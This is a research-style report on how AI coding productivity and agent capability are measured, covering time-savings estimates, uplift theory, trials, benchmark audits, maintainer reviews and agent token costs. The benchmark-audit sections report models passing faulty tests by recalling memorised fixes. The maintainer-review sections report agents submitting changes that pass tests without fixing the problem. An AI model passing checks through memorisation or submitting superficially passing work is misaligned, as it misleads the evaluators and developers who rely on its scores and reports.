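Deng estimated the hours spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. She counted each window once, even if the person was using several agents. To estimate the hours without AI, she had one model summarise each transcript and another estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the background would need to produce the successful parts of the result. The second model was instructed to ignore failed attempts, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents.

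In the invoicing example, this method would count 20 minutes for a developer who typed the first instruction in one window and a correction in another. If the model estimated that the fix would take an hour by hand, the time savings factor would be 3.

The factors for the seven staff ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. Deng calls them a soft upper bound on how much more productive AI made these people, and thinks the true figures are substantially lower.

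One reason is that the model's estimates were probably too high. Deng compared them with 34 estimates by staff, 26 of them by the people who had done the work. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and usually longer. The model could also mistake a failed session for a success if the user left without complaining. Staff also tend to work on things they know well, so they would often have been faster by hand than the generic engineer in the model's instructions.

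Transcripts also leave out work done without an agent. Someone who spends four hours coding at a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, an overall factor of 2.5. The bound is "soft" because the transcripts also leave out other uses of AI. If the same person also saved a lot of time with a chatbot, the overall factor could in principle be higher than the coding factor.

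The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. Running agents in parallel may save time effectively, or it may lead people to start less important tasks just because an agent is free.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, applied a similar method to OpenAI's public repository for Codex. It studied 41 core contributors from April 2025 to June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It then totaled each contributor's estimated hours for each working day, dividing the hours for each pull request evenly over the days on which its author had committed changes.

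| Quarter | Working days, all contributors | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do 24 hours of work by hand in a normal working day, so the last column should count days on which AI made a large difference. Nearly all of the increase came in 2026, after several months with no rise. This fits other signs that agents improved in late 2025, such as the jump in commits among early Claude Code users after Opus 4.5. On three out of four days in the latest quarter, developers still did work that would have taken less than 12 hours by hand.

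The exact percentages depend heavily on how large the models' time estimates are. The models closely agreed on which pull requests were larger, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the estimates were double the true values, a day's work estimated at 24 hours would really take 12, which an engineer could do without AI in a long shift. A consistent error would affect the trend less than the percentages themselves. Like Deng, Epoch treats its results as an upper bound on time saved.

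### Work that people would otherwise have skipped

Both methods value every finished piece of work by how long it would have taken by hand, even if nobody would have done it without AI. That can greatly overstate the gain.

Suppose a developer works for six hours with an agent. In the first four hours, she finishes ordinary work that would have taken six hours by hand. In the other two, she builds a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. She wouldn't have built it without the agent, because it is worth only as much to her as four hours of ordinary work by hand. There are three ways to calculate her uplift.

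| What the calculation compares | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the work she would have done anyway | 6 / 4 | 1.5 |
| Value produced in six hours | (6 + 4) / 6 | 1.7 |
| Time for everything she did with the agent | (6 + 20) / 6 | 4.3 |

The last row corresponds to the estimates from transcripts and pull requests. It accurately shows how long her day's output would have taken by hand, but her work has become only 1.7 times as valuable.

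METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) calls these three measures uplift on old tasks, uplift in value and uplift on new tasks. In the accompanying mathematical note, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, model a person who divides a fixed amount of time T between n kinds of task. Each task of type j takes time t_j, and the person does x_j of them, choosing the amounts that produce the most value within the limit

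t_1 × x_1 + … + t_n × x_n ≤ T

AI reduces some of the times, so the person shifts towards the tasks that have become cheaper. Under simplifying assumptions, it follows that

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The first measure is too low because it ignores the benefit of shifting to tasks that take less time with AI. The last is too high because it counts the hours those tasks would have taken without AI, which the person would not have spent on them. Economists have long known that when prices change, the measured change in the cost of living similarly depends on whether one prices the old basket of goods or the new one.

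METR illustrates the result with an engineer who writes documents and pull requests, and whose output has the value

value = √(documents × pull requests)

A document takes an hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours by hand and one with AI. With this formula, the best plan is always to spend half the time on each. In an eight-hour day, the engineer used to produce 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request, and now produces 4 of each. The old output would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 67%. The new output would have taken 24 hours by hand, an uplift of 200%. Value has risen by a factor of √5, an uplift of 124%.

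If AI only doubled the speed of writing pull requests, the two outer measures would be much closer together, at 33% and 50%. Estimates of how many hours work would take without AI become less informative as agents improve, because people take on more work they would never have done by hand. METR calls such work a "Cadillac task" when it adds little value but AI has made it quick enough to do.

The ordering depends on developers knowing how much AI helps with each task. Developers in the first trial misjudged this, and METR accepts that such mistakes could reverse the ordering. For example, a developer who shifts work towards tasks where AI slows her down could have a lower uplift on new tasks than on old ones.

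Cadillac tasks seem to be common. Deng checked eight pull requests by one colleague and found that the colleague would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. These accounted for about 47% of the estimated hours. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study at one company, engineers described much of their use of agents as work outside their usual tasks, including tasks they would otherwise have put off. Of those who gave a substantive answer about the main value of agents, 31% named speed on their usual tasks, 30% named work in unfamiliar code or technologies, and 24% named exploration and a wider range of tasks worth trying.

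Some of this work is valuable. Someone who can now work in an unfamiliar programming language may do something important that they couldn't do before. But we can't determine its value from the hours it would have taken without AI, which is also one of the difficulties with Kwa's estimate for Anthropic.

METR's trials avoid the worst of this problem, because developers must be prepared to do each task with or without AI. Some of it remains, because by late 2025 developers were choosing tasks knowing that they might be able to use AI. METR therefore thinks the tasks in its trials fall somewhere between the old and the new kind.

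### Asking people about value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about the speed and value of their work. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 48 founders and managers, and 129 academics and PhD students. Respondents estimated how long it would have taken them to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to replace them.

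METR's survey report (May 2026) gives a median increase in speed of 3 times and median increases in value of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. One would expect this gap if people were using AI for a lot of work they would otherwise have skipped.

The respondents also thought that AI's effect was growing. Their median estimate was a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5. But March 2025 fell within METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down. Both results could be right, because the two groups did different work. However, people in the trial also believed that AI had helped them, even though it had slowed them down.

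METR doubts some of the survey answers. Seven people gave a factor of at least 10 on two or more of the questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They knew about the first trial, which may have made their estimates more accurate or just more cautious. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply.

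The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This suggests that people value the tools, though not necessarily because they get more work done with them. Someone might pay to avoid tedious work even if the tools saved no time.

### Newer randomised trials

Researchers can prevent people from changing their tasks by giving everyone the same one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing AI model). METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

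This is more direct evidence than Hua's merge rates that a better model can save people time. Hua's developers were already merging almost everything, so their merge rates had little room to rise, whereas a script can usually be made a little faster. But the pilot covered only one task, which suits agents well because they can run the script and immediately see whether a change has helped. METR compared the two models with each other, not with working by hand, so the 1.8 is the gain from using a better model rather than from using AI at all.

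In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered a much larger trial that does include people without AI. They registered it with 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company and expected about 5,000 of them to attend. Over one day in August, participants worked on 14 tasks in an application whose source code had never appeared online. They were randomly assigned to have no AI, GitHub Copilot with only a small Claude model, or Copilot with stronger Claude models as well. The main outcome is the share of points they earned on hidden tests in the time available.

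The design addresses several of the problems in METR's second trial. Participants did not learn whether they would have AI until they logged in, so they could not refuse to take part or withhold tasks because of it. Unsubmitted tasks score zero instead of dropping out of the comparison, and partly working solutions earn some of the points. However, the researchers removed any task that the strongest model could solve on its first attempt, which probably lowers the estimated benefit of AI for routine work. The participants were also new to the code, unlike METR's maintainers. The trial's registry entry has no results yet.

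To see what people do with the time they save, researchers can give some people an agent and follow all of their work for several months. Fixed tasks cannot show this. Anthropic gave 400 social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents two months of free access to Claude Code, and followed them and a control group for six months. According to Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

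Researchers who had already chosen to use agents were producing more research than those who had not. After six months, access by lottery had not led to more papers, so part of that difference may be a selection effect. But six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper, and many people with access made little use of it. For example, 42% of those with access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group.

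## Whether a passed task is finished work

Anyone who times a task has to decide when it is finished. In METR's first trial, developers put each change through their project's usual review and counted the time they spent on revisions. Coding benchmarks usually have no reviewer and give an agent credit as soon as its code passes a set of automated tests. A project might still reject code that passes, and the tests can also fail code that is good.

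### How an old bug becomes a benchmark task

Many benchmarks built from real repositories use the method of SWE-bench, released in 2023. SWE-bench takes issues that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects and pairs each with the pull request that fixed it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent sees only the issue and the code from before the fix. As in the invoicing example, the agent must then pass all the hidden tests, which include those written for the original fix.

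Testing agents on old issues saves a lot of work because a solution and its tests already exist. But the developers wrote those tests to check their own solution, and they had often settled its details in long discussions that the issue does not record. An agent that starts from the issue alone may solve the problem in a different way and fail those tests.

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three people checking each one, and OpenAI kept 500. It released these in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), and scores on them became a standard part of new model announcements.

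### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other companies to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

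They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Most often, the tests required details that an agent had no way of knowing. In one task, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs ignored a certain kind of annotation in the code. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, although the issue doesn't include that name. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test of the program's behaviour can run.

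In another 18.8% of the audited problems, the tests covered work that the description left out. One pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, but the benchmark's description covers only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that a model has seen the tasks or their solutions during training. SWE-bench uses popular public projects, so their code and release notes are likely to be in the training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, while another model checked that GPT-5 was not giving the answers away. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash recalled the line numbers of a fix when given only the task's identification number.

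Contamination can hide faults in the tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting that the task description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the project's release notes.

Later scores suggest the same problem. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so an agent with no inside knowledge should struggle to score much above 84%. According to R&D World (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%. It failed about 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. Some of those passes may come from good guesses about how a project names things, which is a real skill. Others probably come from memory, and the score doesn't separate the two.

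### The faults in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced it, describes 1,865 tasks from 41 public and private repositories. Most published scores, including those that Hua compared with merge rates, use the 731 public tasks. OpenAI found less contamination there, and no model could recite a complete fix.

The best score on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI carried out another audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one by running the tests and studying the repository, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249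 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark.

Some tasks here also had tests that were too strict, or descriptions that left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. These faults make good work fail. Other tests were too lenient and let incomplete work pass, as would have happened with the invoicing bug if nobody had written a test for May. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. The engineers may have been quicker to see gaps because they knew what else a real project would check.

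The audit could have missed broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag. Reviewers could also have judged too many tasks to be broken, since they knew that every task they reviewed was suspect.

Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, did its own audit of how SWE-Bench Pro grades solutions. It found 8% false positives (wrong solutions that pass) and 25% false negatives (right solutions that fail). If these are shares of the wrong and right solutions respectively, the expected score is

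score = 0.75 × share really solved + 0.08 × share not solved

An agent that really solves 60% of the tasks would score about 48%, and a perfect agent would score 75%. Engineers in OpenAI's audit found faults other than lenient tests in about 180 of the 731 tasks, so a capable agent could expect to pass the other 75%, which is nearly the same ceiling.

But Fable 5 scored 80.0%, above both ceilings. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 34 tasks whose tests or descriptions hinder a correct solution. Perhaps a strong model can get past many of these faults by guessing, or perhaps Fable 5 had seen some of the fixes. Either way, error rates measured with one set of solutions may not apply to a newer model.

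Both companies had an interest in these findings. Datacurve is promoting its own benchmark, and OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro while Anthropic's models held the top scores on it. However, the two audits broadly agree, and outsiders can check the public tasks.

Results on a later revision of the benchmark also suggest that the original tasks were holding scores down. Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2. Based on the gains listed in Hua's study, the same model solved about 79% of the original version. The tasks and the harness may differ between the two versions, so faulty tests may not explain the whole 20-point difference.

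### Scores from one generation to the next

The table lists scores for successive models. Anthropic and OpenAI each reported their own results on the two SWE-bench benchmarks, using their own harnesses, so comparing models from the same company is safer than comparing models from different companies. DeepSWE runs every model in the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent. The scores come from R&D World's table, social media posts collected by Backlist, FlowHunt, which offers access to the models, and a copy of the DeepSWE leaderboard dated 20 June in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026).

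| Model | SWE-bench Verified (company's harness) | SWE-Bench Pro (company's harness) | DeepSWE (mini-SWE-agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 81.2% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 64.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 53.4% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 74% |
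| GPT-5.5 | – | 58.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | – | 56.8% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 55.6% | – |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 50.8% | – |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, solved only 5% of the DeepSWE tasks in the same harness.

Mythos 5 scores 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Some accounts mistakenly give that score for Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, Fable 5 scores slightly lower on some benchmarks because its safety filters occasionally pass a task to Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, the difference is about two of 731 tasks.

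DeepSWE avoids several of the faults described above. Epoch AI describes it as 113 tasks written from scratch for 91 open-source repositories in five programming languages. The solutions were never added to the real projects, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training. Hand-written checks test what the program does, so an agent can choose its own function names. The tasks are also much larger. According to Datacurve, the reference solutions average 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro.

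The order of the companies is much less clear on DeepSWE than on SWE-Bench Pro. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 21 points on SWE-Bench Pro but by only 3 on DeepSWE, where the leaderboard gives margins of error of 4 points for Fable 5 and 6 for GPT-5.5. Different harnesses, contamination and faulty tests could all have contributed to the larger gap on SWE-Bench Pro. Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro and slightly lower on DeepSWE, as one would expect if the two models are about equally good at such tasks.

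The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 changed much less, from 11 points on SWE-Bench Pro to 12 on DeepSWE. The DeepSWE scores may come from different versions of the leaderboard, but the similar gaps are still some evidence that Fable 5 was better at more than passing badly written tests.

The percentages are a poor measure of how much of a developer's work an agent can do, because one model can score 29%, 70% or 95% depending on who chose the tasks. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 scored 29.3% on another benchmark, FrontierCode, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran 17 models three times on each of 21 tasks from Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Fable 5 succeeded in 57 of its 63 runs, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each succeeded in 58.

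Harnesses also change over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", notes a major upgrade to Epoch's harness in February 2026. A model tested after the upgrade could score higher than one tested before it without being better at programming.

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which set records on several outside benchmarks, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The company's own announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), also mentions completed projects, including software migrations that it considers otherwise infeasible. A completed migration is much closer to finished work than a passed test, but a buyer can't work out from a list of successes how often the model fails.

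### How certain one gap is

Even with perfect tests, a score would depend partly on which tasks happened to be in the benchmark. The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro is 80.0 − 69.2 = 10.8 percentage points, or about 79 of the 731 tasks. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if one drew a new set of similar tasks, is

√(0.800 × 0.200 / 731 + 0.692 × 0.308 / 731) ≈ 0.0226

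or about 2.3 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6.4 to 15.2. Chance in the choice of tasks is therefore a poor explanation for the whole gap. It could easily explain the 1.2 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

This formula treats the two scores as if the models had attempted different tasks. They attempted the same ones, and a task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so the true margin of error is probably smaller. In the extreme case where Fable 5 solved every task that Opus 4.8 did plus 79 more, it would be about 2.3 points. Calculating it properly requires both models' results for each task.

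No such interval accounts for faulty tasks. About 180 tasks had faults that can make correct work fail, more than twice the number of tasks separating the two models. In principle, Fable 5's whole lead could come from guessing or remembering what the tests for those tasks required. The similar gap on DeepSWE makes that unlikely, and is stronger evidence of improvement than the narrow interval.

### What maintainers would merge

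A test suite could have none of these faults and still accept code that a maintainer would reject. In a study published in March 2026, METR measured how often this happens by showing agents' solutions to maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified.

METR recruited four active maintainers by email, two from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing framework). The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Epoch AI had already run five models on those issues: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of the resulting pull requests, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

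METR uploaded the changes to private copies of the repositories on GitHub and asked the maintainers to review them as they normally would. It mixed in 47 of the original human fixes and did not say whether a person or an AI had written each change. Since the projects' automated checks could not run on such old code, METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents because nobody had told them to write any.

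The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had accepted all of them. Standards may have changed since then, and maintainers often disagree about what is good enough. On average, they rated the human fixes as 90% of the way to a mergeable change, so many of the rejections were probably about details.

Because the same strictness applies to the agents' code, METR divided their merge rates by the human one:

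adjusted merge rate = share of the agent's changes merged / share of human fixes merged

If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes and 68% of fixes known to have been good enough, the model's adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. This means its changes would be merged half as often as those fixes.

After adjusting for maintainers' general strictness, the models' average merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below their test score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points, so general strictness explains about a third of it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

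That conclusion depends on the human rate of 68%, which comes from only 47 fixes. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. The model in the example would have an adjusted rate of 62% if the human rate were 55%, and 42% if it were 81%. The average gap between tests and maintainers would be large in both cases, at roughly 17 points with the lower human rate and 30 with the higher one.

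METR also applied a lower bar, accepting a change if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes were rated at least 80% of the way there. With this lower bar, the agents' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores, so the main result does not come from maintainers rejecting nearly finished work over minor style issues.

Changes that failed the tests were counted as rejected without a review. This would understate the agents' performance if the tests had wrongly failed many good solutions, as OpenAI's audit suggests they sometimes do. However, maintainers did review 31 failed changes, covering 27 issues, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid solution for only one of those issues. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI audited problems that its model kept failing, where faulty tests are much more common.

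### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The change did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or it was poor quality, for example long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Some of these failures are much more serious than others. A developer can tidy up clumsy code in a few minutes, but one who trusts a passing test may release a fix that does not work.

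The mix of reasons for failure changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Maintainers accepted barely more changes from Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Opus 4 failed only on code quality in many tasks where the older model would have failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

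A model whose test score rises while its merge rate stays flat can still be getting better. If it now writes clumsy fixes where it used to write wrong ones, it saves the developer work even if the maintainer still asks for changes.

METR also examined whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' merge rates was growing. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be zero. The difference shrank to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score. METR calls this only weak evidence that benchmarks exaggerate the pace of progress, and a sample of five models and three projects could hardly provide stronger evidence.

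The size of the gap helps explain why AI slowed experienced developers down in METR's first trial. The slowdown was surprising because the best models of early 2025 could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. But if maintainers would have rejected about half of those solutions, developers on large projects had good reason to spend so much time checking and repairing AI's output.

METR does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainer's comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work. Better instructions might also have prevented many complaints about style. Watanabe and colleagues found that many of the pull requests accepted in the live projects they studied had first needed revision.

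The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and newer models may write code that maintainers like better. The original fixes averaged only about 17 lines. Longer changes give a reviewer more to object to, so the gap could be wider on larger tasks, even with a better model.

Some newer benchmarks are designed to grade quality automatically. For its Senior SWE-Bench, Snorkel AI (2026) reports a "basic" rate for code that behaves correctly and a "tasteful" rate that also takes into account bloated code and the conventions of the codebase. Claude Opus 5 had a basic rate of 62.1%, a 40% improvement on Opus 4.8, or about 18 percentage points. Because the basic rate measures only behaviour, showing whether the gap between working code and good code is closing would require comparing both rates across model generations and checking that maintainers agree with the automatic judgement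 of taste.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand over

Benchmarks and METR's review both use old issues that somebody else chose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) instead looks at what happens to the tasks that OpenAI's own researchers give to coding agents, including writing code, running experiments and monitoring the training of new models.

For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that the share agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

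An AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure wherever it could find out how the task had ended. Nobody ran hidden tests on the work. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and sorted the rest by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), a September report with the same main title, describes this method. OpenAI updated the method for the November figures, so the details may have changed.

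Leaving out uncertain cases can change the reported completion rate a lot. In an invented example, researchers hand agents 100 tasks, and the classifier labels 32 as completed unaided, 38 as not completed, and 30 as uncertain. The reported rate is 32 out of 70, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32%, if every uncertain task failed, to 62%, if every one succeeded. An outcome could be uncertain because the researcher gave up without saying so, or because the result was fine and needed no further comment.

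The classifier can also label a plausible but incorrect result as correct. OpenAI acknowledges that measures of success are harder to develop and validate than counts of code. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed by the company still criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". The owner of a task classified as complete may still have to clean up the result, just as a maintainer may be annoyed by a change that passes the tests.

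Success also varied with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Monitoring mostly requires an agent to notice when something goes wrong and report it. Writing code that serves models is closer to what maintainers of big projects do, because the code has to run fast and work with a large existing system.

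These differences make the rise since March hard to interpret. If monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of the work that researchers handed over, and writing serving code made up the rest, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. This assumes constant success rates of 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, and it reported in September that monitoring was among the uses that grew most between January and August.

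It is just as possible that researchers shifted toward harder tasks. People tend to give an agent harder work once they trust it, and OpenAI reports that its researchers were delegating increasingly complex tasks. Within a band of two to four hours, harder tasks would lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement. The estimates show that agents were finishing a larger share of the work they received, but not how much of the increase came from better models and how much from researchers choosing tasks better.

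OpenAI's September report includes a sign of success that does not depend on the classifier. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Researchers would probably have kept asking colleagues for help if the agents' answers had not worked.

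The rates also leave out tasks that agents completed with some help. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs help on such a task can still save the researcher most of a day, so the share of tasks completed unaided is a poor measure of how often the agent was useful.

Anthropic uses a looser standard for its own staff. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The figure gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It is a share of the company's work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate,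 so comparing the two can't tell us which company's agents finish more.

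## What a task costs

An agent that finishes 80% of its tasks may be a worse buy than one that finishes 60% if its attempts cost more or people spend longer checking its results. The price of an attempt is easier to measure than the checking time, because the company that runs the model counts and bills every token.

### How the price of a run adds up

Model companies charge separately for fresh input, cached input and output. Fresh input is text the model has not processed before. Cached input is the part of a prompt that repeats the beginning of an earlier prompt word for word. The company keeps the results of processing that text the first time, so it charges much less when the text is repeated. Output is the text the model writes, which costs the most per token. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and compares their prices, reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence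 Index* (2026) that a million tokens of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 as fresh input, $0.40 as cached input and $40 as output.

Cached input accumulates because the harness resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. Suppose an agent starts with a 20,000-token prompt and calls the model 40 times. If each call adds 500 tokens of model output and 2,500 tokens of command output, such as the contents of a file, each prompt is 3,000 tokens longer than the last.

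| Kind of token | Tokens in the run | Cost at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 137,000 | $1.10 | 35% |
| Cached input | 3,003,000 | $1.20 | 39% |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.80 | 26% |
| Total | 3,160,000 | $3.10 | 100% |

Rereading accounts for 95% of the tokens and is the largest item on the bill. Without the discount for cached input, the run would cost about $26. (The example leaves out the extra charge that some companies make for storing text in the cache.)

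Longer runs cost disproportionately more because prompts get longer as the run goes on. If the harness didn't shorten the conversation, a run with 80 calls instead of 40 would cost about $8, and rereading would make up 54% of that.

Bigger discounts on cached input have recently made rereading a smaller part of the bill. At the prices of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, rereading would have made up 56% of the cost of the 40-call run. Anthropic cut its price for cached input from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated that without this cut, Claude Fable 5.1 would have cost about $5.16 per task on its general test of AI models. The cut saved about $1.40 per task. Those figures imply that the model reread nearly 1.9 million tokens per task, and that rereading fell from about 36% of the cost to 12%.

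Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the model Kimi K3 2,700 times on five coding tasks. Output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. Fresh input made up 13.4% of the cost, which leaves about 35% for rereading. Smékal concludes that developers would save more by reducing the number of steps than by trimming the input. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites an experiment in which trimming 38.4% of the tokens that tools returned raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to work out what was missing.

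### Running the same task again

Two runs of the same agent on the same task can cost very different amounts. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified four times, using the OpenHands harness. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In the most extreme case, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task.

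Smékal found a similar spread. Costs for the same task and settings typically varied by a factor of 1.34 in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). If the costs follow a bell curve on that scale, the most expensive of four runs should cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest. A 30-fold gap would then be almost impossible, so the agent had probably got stuck in the most extreme of Bai and colleagues' runs.

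More expensive runs were not reliably more successful. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. All four runs had the same settings, so a high cost was often a sign that the run was going badly. The result doesn't show that paying for a higher effort setting, which makes a model reason for longer, is a waste of money.

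The models also used more tokens per task on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about 2 million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot recognize when a task is beyond them. OpenAI found faulty tests when it audited the benchmark, so some of the 100 failed tasks may have been impossible to pass.

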